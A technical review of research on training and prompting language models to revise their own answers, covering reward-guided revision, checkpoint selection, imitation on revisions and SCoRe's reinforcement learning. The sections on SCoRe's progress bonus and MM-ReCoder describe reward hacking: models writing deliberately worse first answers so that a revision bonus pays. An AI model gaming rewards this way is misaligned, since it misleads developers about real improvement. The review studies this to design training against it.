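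The advantage depended on the question's difficulty. With 128 attempts per question, the system did best on easy questions when it used all the attempts in one chain of revisions. On harder questions, it did best with a mixture of separate chains and revisions, presumably because a chain that starts with the wrong approach tends to stay with it. By choosing the mixture according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched or beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the attempts, for example 64 instead of 256. However, they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers and did not count that computation, so a deployed system could not make the same saving without a way to estimate difficulty that takes much less computation.

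### Revising only some answers

Several later systems use the reward model earlier, to decide which problems need revision. *MAgICoRe* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) starts with 40 solutions per problem and scores them with an ORM and a PRM. It treats a problem as hard, and revises its solutions, only if the most common answer scores poorly and the scores do not clearly favour any one answer. Otherwise, it chooses an answer by a vote weighted by the reward scores.

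On hard problems, the language model gets each solution with the PRM's score beside each step, and writes feedback on the low-scoring steps. A second prompt uses the feedback to rewrite the solution. The ORM then selects the best 40 of the 80 old and new solutions, and the weighted vote decides the answer. Chen and colleagues use the ORM for this selection because the PRM has already shaped the feedback, so revisions might score well with the PRM without being better. The process can repeat up to three times.

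With Llama-3-8B, one round gave an average accuracy of 74.2% on five maths tests, compared with 71.0% for best-of-120, while generating about 55 solutions per problem. Three rounds gave 75.6%. An experiment on two of the tests shows how much selectivity matters:

| Method | MMLU (maths part) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-120 | 62.6% | 41.4% |
| Weighted vote, no revision | 64.7% | 44.0% |
| Revise every problem | 60.9% | 38.8% |
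| Revise hard problems only | 67.3% | 46.0% |

Revising every answer scored 3.8 points lower on MMLU and 5.2 points lower on MATH than the weighted vote, while revising only hard problems scored 2.6 and 2.0 points higher. About half of the system's lead over best-of-120 came from the vote, before any revision.

The evidence that the PRM helps by locating errors is weaker. When Chen and colleagues replaced its step scores with random numbers, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on MMLU and 2.2 points on MATH, a difference of 11 problems out of 500 on MATH. Using reward models to identify hard problems was 1.0 to 2.6 points more accurate than asking Llama to identify them, depending on the test and the prompt.

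*Unilaw-R1* (2025) applies much the same design to legal reasoning. It revises only solutions that score below a threshold, then uses an ORM to keep the best half of the original and revised solutions.

A reward model can also judge each answer as it arrives and determine when to stop. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Thinking through Reasoning-Enhanced Reward Models*, call this method Distillation-Reinforcement-Reasoning, or DRR. To collect training data, they check a language model's answer to a question against the answer key. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again, seeing its earlier attempts, up to four times in all. Each attempt becomes an example labelled "accept" or "reject", and a small classifier with 783 million parameters learns to predict the label. At test time, the classifier replaces the answer key. The language model keeps answering until the classifier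 accepts an answer. If the classifier rejects five answers, the system abstains.

Across four multiple-choice tests, DRR raised Llama 3 8B from 72.5% to 81.8% and GPT-4 from 86.1% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4 to criticise itself lowered its accuracy to 83.4%. But DRR's classifier was trained on the training questions of the same four tests, and fine-tuning Llama directly on those questions gave 79.8%. Two of the tests, WinoGrande and PIQA, offer only two options, so rejecting one answer leaves the model only one alternative. On WinoGrande, Llama gained 18 points with DRR and 17 with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of DRR's gain therefore probably comes from the classifier learning to answer the questions and the language model changing its answer when the classifier rejects it.

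Wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because it ends the process, whereas a rejection leads to another attempt that may be right. Yang and colleagues therefore gave "reject" examples three times the weight in training. This raised Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 75.2% to 77.4%. A classifier almost four times as large, without the weighting, reached 80.0%. Abstentions were rare. On CommonSenseQA, the reported scores imply that the system with Llama abstained on about 1% of questions and answered 17% wrongly, so the classifier accepted most of the errors that remained.

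If a program can detect failure, a system can decide when to revise without a learned model. *Adaptive Test-Time Inference for Text2Cypher with Trace Budgeting and Selective Refinement* (2026) tests systems that translate questions into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases. The system runs every query and revises only those that fail. In one analysis, 66 of 789 queries failed and revision corrected 42 of them. Because queries that run successfully are never revised, revision can't break them, but any that return the wrong data go uncorrected.

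If the language model makes the decision, it may revise almost nothing. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that Self-Refine stopped after one round of feedback on most questions because the model had accepted its first draft. Shridhar and colleagues found that an Asker trained to answer only yes or no never asked for a revision, but it began to do so when they trained it to pose sub-questions first. Another approach is to train the policy to decide, as in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) and *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025), with rewards that penalise harmful or unnecessary revisions.

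### Choosing a model or a checkpoint

Developers can also use the reward to choose a whole language model, not just an answer to one question. During training, they save copies of the language model at intervals, called checkpoints, and might later choose the one whose revisions earn the highest reward. They make this choice once, and the chosen checkpoint can then run without a reward model.

Kumar and colleagues did something close to this. In their reinforcement learning runs, they kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward. In SCoRe's final stage, that reward covers both answers and includes a bonus for improvement. They note that a small held-out set of problems would also work for choosing the checkpoint. Their results show that a checkpoint chosen by training reward can revise well, but they don't show whether another rule would have found a better one.

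The accuracy of the revised answers is a risky criterion because it also depends on the first answers. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned models, one model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 54.2% on revision, while another had 55.0% both times and neither fixed nor broke a single answer. Choosing by the reward of the revisions would select the second model, which had learned not to revise. This may be the right choice for someone who only wants accurate answers, although the revision step then wastes computation. Choosing by improvement alone, however, favours models with poor first answers.

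Snell and colleagues found that validation loss, another common criterion, was a poor guide to when to stop training. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts held-out training examples, and developers usually stop when it begins to rise. But checkpoints of the revision model from well after that point were much better at revising. Snell and colleagues think this is because the held-out examples, assembled from the original model's answers, no longer resembled what the fine-tuned model wrote. They chose a checkpoint from slightly after the loss began to rise.

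The most direct comparison of selection rules concerns ordinary answers rather than revisions. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of up to about a billion parameters with GRPO and saved ten checkpoints per run. They compared choosing a checkpoint by training reward, choosing by reward on held-out questions, and taking the last one. Their own method averages the training reward over only the questions the model was least certain about, judged by the probabilities it gave its answers.

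No rule for choosing a checkpoint was consistently best. After training on GSM8K, Falcon3-1B scored 20.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH when Nguyen and colleagues chose the checkpoint by their own method, 18.5% when they chose it by training reward, and 17.5% when they used the last one. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 21.5% with held-out reward, 21.0% with the last checkpoint, 20.3% with their method and 19.7% with training reward. For Qwen3-0.6B, the choice made almost no difference on this test. They ran each setup with only three random seeds, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. If training reward is an unreliable guide even for single answers, it may be worse for revisions, where the same total reward can come from better first answers or better corrections.

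It is easier to properly compare how well finished models revise, because everyone can use the same held-out questions. *RefineBench* (2025), for example, has a model answer and then revise over several turns, while another language model checks each version against a fixed list of criteria. In one setting the model gets no feedback and decides when to stop, and in another it learns which criteria it missed. Scoring every version lets researchers compare models by how much they improve as well as by their final answers. These scores don't show whether a checkpoint chosen by its revision reward during training would do best on such a test, and there is still little direct evidence on that.

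## Can revisions picked by reward serve as training examples?

A scorer that can choose between two answers can also choose training examples, and the finished model can then revise without the scorer. In the simplest recipe, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers keep only the revisions that score well and train the model to write them when it sees the question and the first answer. For each example, the loss is

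−log π(revision | question, first answer).

Viewed as a policy-gradient update, this training gives every kept revision an advantage of 1 and every discarded one an advantage of 0. It makes good revisions more probable but does not directly make bad ones less probable. Some versions also use the bad answers as labelled training examples. In a comparison run for *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a frozen teacher model corrects a wrong answer, and the student trains on both texts, with the correction marked as correct and the original as incorrect.

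### Pairing worse answers with better ones

A model that rarely corrects itself produces few successful revisions to train on. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building revisions out of independent answers. One model, the generator, writes many answers to each question, and a scorer rates them. Any worse answer can then be paired with a better one to the same question, as if the better answer were a revision of the worse one. A separate model, the corrector, learns to turn the worse answer into the better one.

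Training draws a pair (y, y′) with probability proportional to

exp( α·[v(y′) − v(y)] + β·s(y, y′) ),

where v is the score and s measures how similar the two answers are. A larger α favours big improvements, and a larger β favours revisions that keep most of the draft. The corrector then revises answers from the pool, its scored revisions join the pool, and the cycle repeats with new pairs.

For maths, the generator and corrector were versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, and both wrote short programs. The scorer ran each program and compared the result with the answer key. When the corrector revised every answer once, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 98.3% on MultiArith (simple word problems), from 49.0% to 73.5% on a mixture of four arithmetic sets, and from 8.6% to 21.3% on GSM8K.

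Welleck and colleagues also had the corrector revise only the wrong answers, using the answer key to identify them. Accuracy was then 99.2% on MultiArith, 78.2% on the mixture and 24.2% on GSM8K. The two settings differ only in the right answers that the corrector spoils, so the break rate can be calculated from the gap between them. It was about 1% on MultiArith, 10% on the mixture and 35% on GSM8K. The GSM8K corrector was no better at leaving right answers alone than the prompted models in earlier sections, but it still raised accuracy because the generator had so few right answers to spoil.

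It's also unclear how much the corrector used the draft. It trained on many correct programs that the generator had never trained on, and the main comparisons don't include a model of the same size trained to write those programs from scratch. Requiring each revision to score higher than its draft did help, though. On the arithmetic mixture, with only wrong answers revised, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 62.4% without that requirement.

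The same method works with a learned scorer. Welleck and colleagues used Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, to make GPT-2's text less offensive. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 2.6%, slightly below the 3.5% for the best reinforcement learning method in their comparison. But the classifier supplied both the training and test scores, so some of this improvement may be specific to it.

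### Using revisions to improve first answers

A developer can also leave the first answer out of the training example, so that the model learns to write the revision straight away. This improves the model's first answers but does not teach it to revise. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts.

Scheurer and colleagues had an OpenAI model summarize each of 5,000 posts, and a hired annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions using this feedback. To score each revision, the researchers asked the same model, in five differently worded prompts, whether it improved the summary by incorporating the feedback. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the revision with the highest average probability of "Yes" from the post alone.

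The scorer was weak. Human judges preferred its choice to a randomly chosen revision 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, while they preferred the longest revision 65.0% of the time. But the revisions were good. Judges preferred a randomly chosen revision to the original summary 63.9% of the time, and the scorer's choice 69.1% of the time. Even revisions written without human feedback were preferred to the original 59.4% of the time.

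Judges preferred summaries from the model fine-tuned on revisions to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the model that wrote the original summaries. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the original summaries gave 27.3%, which accounts for more than half of the gain. The revisions added the other 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7 on each figure. Sampling 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model and choosing one with a reward model trained on human comparisons raised the rate to 50.8%, a much larger gain than from fine-tuning on revisions.

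### Weighting several attempts by reward

In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to answer and keep revising, using a method they call RISE. The model makes several attempts at a maths problem, with a fixed prompt to try again after each one. For every attempt, the developers obtain a better response for the model to learn from, either from a stronger teacher model or by taking the best of 16 samples from the model itself. A checker gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0.

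RISE keeps the low-scoring responses but gives them less weight. The basic version multiplies the log-probability of each response by exp(r/τ). With τ = 1, a right response counts 2.7 times as much as a wrong one, and a smaller τ widens the gap. Qu and colleagues centre these weights on the average for each problem, because otherwise training concentrated on easy problems the model already solved. After each round, they collect new attempts from the updated model, so the examples contain its current mistakes. In their ablations on GSM8K, weighting all the data worked better than keeping only the successes, and training on responses to the model's own attempts worked better than training on expert data alone.

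At test time, the model makes five attempts and the most common answer is chosen, so the reported gains combine the effects of revision and voting. The table separates these effects by comparing this vote with a vote over five independent answers from the same trained model. All results are on GSM8K.

| Model and source of better responses | First answer | Vote over five independent answers | Vote over five successive attempts |
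|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, teacher | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B, teacher | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B, own samples | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, own samples | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

With a teacher, successive attempts scored 4 points higher than independent ones for Llama 2 and almost 9 points higher for Mistral. On the harder MATH problems, successive attempts again scored about 9 points higher for Mistral, while Llama 2 scored 10.4% either way. Without a teacher, successive attempts scored 5 to 7 points lower than independent ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to running only one round of training.

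In the runs without a teacher, most of the improvement came in the first answer. Training raised the accuracy of Llama 3's first answers from 45.3% to 65.6%, but it raised the further gain over five attempts only from 7.2 points to 8.2. For Mistral, the paper reports a gain of 6.6 points over five attempts after training, but the two accuracies in its table are only 2.7 points apart, less than the 5.3 points the model gained before training.

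### Training on written reflections

Training examples can also include a written reflection, as every example does in *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Small models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from 17 datasets. When an answer was wrong according to the answer key, the model wrote a reflection on the cause and then a new answer. Li and colleagues varied the reflection instructions and collected about 460,000 reflections, of which only 14% led to a right answer.

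They used this material in four ways. Two are filtered imitation: the model learns from reflections that led to right answers, with the reflection and the revision trained either together or in two stages. The other two use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred text r⁺ and a rejected text r⁻ by minimising

−log σ( β log[π(r⁺)/π_ref(r⁺)] − β log[π(r⁻)/π_ref(r⁻)] ).

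This is the preference loss for reward models, with log-probability ratios in place of the scores. The policy therefore learns directly from the comparison, and the rejected reflection r⁻ also affects training. In one version, the preferred reflection led to a right answer and the rejected one to a wrong answer. In the other, both led to right answers, and GPT-4o chose which one to prefer.

On LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, Llama 3's first answers were 30.2% accurate. Prompting the model to reflect raised accuracy to 36.2%. The two DPO versions raised it to 41.8% and 39.2%, and imitation raised it to 43.8% in one stage or 49.4% in two. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, one-stage imitation raised accuracy from 38.2% to 71.2%.

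These gains look much less impressive because the answer key was also used to choose which test answers to revise. LogiQA questions have four options, so a model that dropped its wrong choice and guessed among the other three would reach 53.5%, more than any of the four trained versions. Several of the BIG-bench tasks are even easier to guess this way. StrategyQA, for example, has yes/no questions, so learning that the first answer was wrong reveals the right one.

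The revising model had also trained on questions from the same benchmark, while the model writing the first answers had not. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on LogiQA's questions and answers, without reflection or a second attempt, gave 46.6%. That is close to the 49.4% of the best reflective version, so much of the improvement could come from the revising model being better at LogiQA rather than from reflection.

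Li and colleagues ran one test without the answer key, in which the untrained Llama 3 decided which of its LogiQA answers to revise. One-stage imitation fell from 43.8% to 32.8%, barely above the accuracy of the first answers. The two-stage version scored 50.2%, slightly higher than with the key. If the revisions were the same, the model's choices couldn't score higher than choices made with the key, so the difference of four questions out of 500 must come from different samples. The two-stage result is the best evidence in the study that such training can help without an answer key, although it still doesn't show that the reflections were responsible.

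With a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B, training added little. On LogiQA, asking for a second attempt without any reflection gave 63.0%, and none of the trained versions did better.

### The same recipes without a verdict

Kumar and colleagues tested filtered imitation on a single model that had to write both the first answer and the revision, and was not told at test time whether its first answer was right. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer MATH problems and revise its answers, then built two kinds of training set. For STaR, named after an earlier method for training reasoning, they kept only the runs in which a wrong answer became right, and repeated the sampling and training three times. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem, as Welleck and colleagues had, but trained one model instead of a separate corrector and did only one round. They also made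 a version of each with added examples in which both answers were right.

| Training examples | First answers right | Revisions right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

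Training on successful corrections increased the accuracy lost by revising from 11.2 points to 14.2. The first answer was wrong in every training example, so the model had no examples of leaving a correct answer alone. Adding examples in which both the first and revised answers were right turned the loss into a gain of 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test problems. The break rate fell steeply, but the fix rate also fell by more than half.

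Pair-SFT did best, with a gain of 1.8 points, or nine problems. It corrected only 0.8 points more of the problems than the untrained model did but spoiled 12.2 points fewer, so almost all of its improvement over that model came from spoiling fewer problems. Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples is the model from the discussion of checkpoints that had learned not to revise.

### Distribution shift and behaviour collapse

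Kumar and colleagues diagnosed two causes. The first is distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's first answers, but at test time the fine-tuned model revises its own first answers, which contain different mistakes.

To test this, they measured how well a model corrected two sets of first answers during Pair-SFT training: a fixed set from the original model and new ones from the model being trained. The model got much better at correcting the fixed answers on training problems and slightly better on held-out ones, but it got substantially worse at correcting its own new answers. A developer who measured only the fixed set would have missed this decline and concluded that the model was learning to revise.

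Their programming experiments with Gemini 1.0 Pro show a similar gap. After Pair-SFT, the model repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and close to the 60.6% that Kumar and colleagues reached with reinforcement learning. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the model without this training gained 3 points by revising. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these changes amount to a net loss of three correct programs and a net gain of five, but they agree with the maths result.

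Distribution shift may also help explain why Welleck and colleagues saw much larger gains from similar pairs. Their generator stayed frozen, so the corrector was trained and tested on the same kind of mistakes. Still, a corrector can evidently handle some change in which model wrote the answers. When they gave the GPT-Neo corrector wrong answers from a much larger GPT-3 model, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 36.8% to 45.0%, and training on that model's own answers raised accuracy only slightly more, to 45.9%. The GPT-Neo generator was also right only 8.6% of the time on GSM8K, which left far more to fix than Gemini's first answers did on MATH.

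The second cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to repeat its first answer with little or no change. Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between each pair of answers (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) and divided it by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

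An imitation loss makes this likely. Much of a good revision repeats the first answer, so a model can greatly lower the loss by learning to copy, and the few tokens that correct the mistake account for only a small part of the loss. Right-to-right examples strengthen the tendency to copy. This explanation fits Pair-SFT with those examples well, but it fits plain STaR less well, because that model made more than a third of its right answers wrong. Its edits, even if small, often changed the result.

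Collecting new examples from the current model addresses distribution shift but not collapse, because a model that mostly copies its first answers will produce mostly examples of copying. Keeping only successful corrections removes those examples, but then the model again lacks examples of right answers that should be left unchanged.

Training on many corrections doesn't guarantee a higher fix rate either. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment by Kang and colleagues that varied the share of reflections that turned a wrong answer right from none to all. The probability that Llama 3.1 8B then corrected a wrong answer was 5.0% with no such reflections in the data, 5.8% with half and 5.3% with all. Models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The proposed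 explanation is that imitation raises the probability of the whole text without distinguishing a good decision to try again from a good new attempt.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a more favourable result from training models on 6,000 revisions of their own wrong answers. Average accuracy rose by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 9.2 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, more than after training on 15,000 expert solutions or 15,000 of the models' own right answers. Filtering the revisions for correctness was important. Revision examples can thus improve accuracy more than ordinary ones, but in the direct test of revising, the model was told whether its first answer was right, so the test doesn't show that the model can find its own mistakes.

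Imitation can also improve on the original model but fall well short of reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false statements. In one of its two tests, the model fine-tuned by imitation did 8 points better than the original but more than 15 points worse than the model trained with reinforcement learning. In the other test, which also counted how often the model made false statements in the first place, imitation reduced false statements overall by less than a third as much as reinforcement learning did.

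## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to correct its first answer?

In reinforcement learning, the model revises its own current answers throughout training, which avoids the distribution shift that comes from training on stored revisions. The model can still collapse into repeating its first answer. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), adds a strong KL penalty on the first answer and a progress bonus. SCoRe gets its correctness rewards from an answer checker, which it uses only during training.

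### Why ordinary two-turn training collapses

In the simplest setup, the model answers a problem, receives a standard instruction to correct any error, and answers again. The checker scores the second answer, and the update changes only that answer's probability. Kumar and colleagues found that both answers became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow, although they had expected the second to improve more. The model soon learned to keep the same final answer on most second attempts.

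Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that two different policies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can either find and repair its mistakes or give the best first answer it can and repeat it. A large model can learn either policy, and repeating is simpler because the model doesn't have to assess what it wrote. They argue that only the policy of repairing mistakes carries over to new problems.

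The model's starting point probably matters too. Before training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points, so the model could recover that loss just by copying every first answer, without learning anything about errors. Once it copies almost every answer, it rarely produces a successful correction for the reward to reinforce.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *MM-ReCoder* for a collapse in a different task. Their model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, takes a picture of a chart and writes Python code to reproduce it. It then receives the chart that its code drew, or the error message if the code failed, and revises the code. Before reinforcement learning, if the first version had already rendered a chart, revising it lowered the score by an average of 0.54 points out of 100.

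They then trained both turns together with GRPO, using the final chart's score as the reward. The share of programs that the model repeated unchanged rose from 2.3% to 46.9%, and revision improved only 3.4% of charts. The model could see its own chart beside the original, so feedback between attempts evidently doesn't prevent collapse.

### SCoRe's two stages

Stage I trains the revisions while holding the first answers in place. It maximises the average of

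r₂ − β₂ · KL( π(first answer | x) ‖ π_ref(first answer | x) ).

Here x is the problem, r₂ is the checker's score for the revision, and π_ref is the frozen base model. After the model answers and revises, the update makes a correct revision more probable. The penalty, with weight β₂, pulls the first answers towards the base model's. A weaker KL penalty, with weight β₁, also applies throughout training. For maths, β₂ was 0.1 and β₁ was 0.01, a ratio of ten. For programming, the ratio was 25.

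This prevents the model from improving its first answer and then copying it. The model can still copy its unimproved first answers, but then its revisions would be only about as accurate as the base model's first answers. To do better, it has to correct mistakes. A better first answer should also lead to a better second one, but Kumar and colleagues keep the first answers from improving because they want Stage II to start from a model that often changes its answers.

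Stage II drops the heavy penalty and trains both answers. With r₁ as the checker's score for the first answer, the rewards are

first answer: r₁

revision: r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

The second term of the revision's reward is the progress bonus, with α set to 10. It is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had the model revise stored first answers from the base model, which they found especially helpful when training data was limited.

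### What the progress bonus rewards

Adding the two rewards gives r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). The four possible outcomes are:

| First answer | Revision | Reward for first answer | Reward for revision | Sum | Sum if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + α | 1 + α | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −α | 1 − α | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If α is above 1, a wrong first answer that the model later fixes earns the largest sum. If the training credited the first answer with that whole sum, the model could earn more by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them.

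It would not even need to be good at fixing them. With fix rate f and break rate b, the expected sum is 2 − (1 + α)b after a right first answer and (1 + α)f after a wrong one. Starting with a wrong answer therefore pays whenever

f + b > 2/(1 + α).

With α = 10, the threshold is about 18%. The untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash is already above it, at about 40%, mainly because it changes so many right answers to wrong ones, each of which earns a total reward of −9. Deliberate mistakes could also be easier to fix than genuine ones.

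SCoRe avoids the problem by crediting each answer only with its own reward. Kumar and colleagues mention this in an appendix, where they describe it as a discount factor of 0. The discount factor, γ, sets how much of a later reward counts towards earlier text. For any γ, the credit for the first answer is

(1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

The first answer gets more credit for being wrong and then corrected than for being right and staying right only if γα is above 1. In SCoRe, γα is 0, and the first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the second answer. The ablation results are consistent with this, since first-answer accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

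Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model still collapsed into repeating its answers. But γα was only 0.8, so the run didn't test whether a large bonus with shared credit would encourage deliberate mistakes.

With γ = 0, the bonus also makes the revision's correctness count eleven times as much, on average, relative to the first-answer reward and the KL penalty. After a wrong first answer, a right revision earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, a right revision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10, so the difference is 11 either way. The rest of the bonus, −αr₁, is already fixed when the model starts its revision, so it has no effect on the average policy gradient. Multiplying r₂ by 11 should therefore have about the same effect, apart from differences in sampling noise, but the ablations don't include this comparison.

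When the first answer shares credit for the final result, a model can learn to write very poor first answers so that it can improve on them. This happened in Tang and colleagues' joint training, where GRPO credited the first program with the reward for the whole run. After they added a bonus of just 0.1 whenever the second chart scored higher than the first, the average score of the first charts fell from 81.8 to 66.7, and the share of first programs that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%.

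With the bonus, the model improved 87.5% of its charts, but the final charts scored 84.3, compared with 83.9 without the bonus. Almost all of the apparent progress therefore came from worse first charts. A small bonus was enough to make the first charts worse because their scores did not otherwise affect the reward. When Tang and colleagues added half of the first chart's score to the reward, the first charts recovered, but the model went back to repeating its code in 55.6% of cases.

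### SCoRe's results

For maths, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested it on HumanEval's 164 problems.

| Test and model | First answers right | Revisions right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
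| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 5.8% |

On MATH, the trained model fixed 29 wrong answers and broke 7 right ones. Self-correction lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after, a 15.6-point improvement that is the paper's headline figure. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of wrong answers fixed rose more noticeably because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix.

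The untrained model's first answers are a more practical baseline, since nobody would use revisions that lower accuracy. SCoRe's final answers were 11.8 points more accurate than that baseline. Better first answers contributed 7.4 points of the gain, and revision contributed the other 4.4.

The HumanEval result is stronger evidence that the model learned to revise. The trained model's first programs solved two fewer problems than the untrained model's, so the whole improvement came from revision. Revising fixed 25 programs and broke 5, a net gain of 20 out of 164. Even on a test this small, a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

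Kumar and colleagues note that the model often keeps the correct part of a solution and writes out more steps where it had miscalculated. In one published example, a matrix problem, a sign error made the last entry −13. When revising, the model wrote out the two vectors it had to add and got −7. In another, a programming problem, the first version crashed on negative numbers because it tried to convert the minus sign into a digit. The revised program took the absolute value first.

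SCoRe trains only one round of revision. When Kumar and colleagues let the model make up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

### Which parts of SCoRe matter?

Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained the model on MATH:

| Training | First answers right | Revisions right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
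| Reward for first answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Filtered imitation (STaR) in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

When either Stage I or the bonus was removed, the model still gained from revision, but only about half as much. Removing the bonus led to nine fewer correct answers out of 500, and removing Stage I led to fifteen fewer. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so it is weak evidence about which of the two matters more.

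Final accuracy was six points lower when Stage II used filtered imitation instead of reinforcement learning, even though training started from the same kind of Stage I model. Evidently, a good starting model was not enough without reinforcement learning in Stage II.

The strongest baseline for SCoRe is a model rewarded only for its first answers, which were 61.8% accurate. SCoRe's revised answers were only 2.6 points more accurate, a difference of 13 problems, and SCoRe had to write two solutions to each problem. Ordinary training on single answers therefore provides much of the apparent benefit of learning to revise.

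Revising an answer is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than other uses of the same computation. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Sampling all 32 independently and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points, about 3 points more. However, a revision takes somewhat more computation than an independent solution because the model also has to read its first answer. The comparison does not include a vote over independent answers from the model trained only on first answers, whose accuracy would have started 1.8 points higher.

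### Changing the reward and the feedback

Other systems handle the two answers differently. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen et al., 2026) alternates between training first answers and training revisions. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten et al., 2026) proposes CAL-GRPO, which adjusts the credit for each attempt according to how likely later attempts are to succeed. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a model to write database queries and rewards a correct query less if it comes late. All of these systems mainly score answers, not the content of written reflections on them.

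| System | What earns reward | Feedback between attempts | Revises at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Each answer's correctness, plus a progress bonus for the revision | None | Yes |
| ThinkTwice | Each answer's correctness | None | Yes |
| MM-ReCoder | The quality of the final chart | The rendered chart or an error message | Yes |
| CAL-GRPO | Each attempt's correctness, with a weight for each attempt | A message that the attempt was wrong | Yes, with the same message |
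| Progress-SQL | Correctness, progress and whether the query runs | Differences from the reference query, in training only | No |

Only SCoRe and ThinkTwice test intrinsic self-correction. CAL-GRPO has oracle feedback, and a run stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer. MM-ReCoder's feedback comes from running the code rather than from an answer key, so a user could also supply it in practice.

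### Comparing revisions of the same answer

To prevent collapse, Tang and colleagues first train the model only on its revisions. The model writes one program and then eight revisions of it, and GRPO compares the revisions with one another. A second stage trains the model on both turns together, using the score of the final chart. The order is the same as in SCoRe, but the first stage has no penalty to keep the first answers from changing, and they improved somewhat during training anyway.

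The table compares these arrangements on ChartMimic, a chart-reproduction test. To save time, Tang and colleagues used only a rule-based reward for this comparison. It checks the output's format and the chart's type, layout, text and colours.

| Training | First chart | Second chart | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns together | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Both turns, with bonus and credit for the first chart | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
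| Revisions of a shared first program | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
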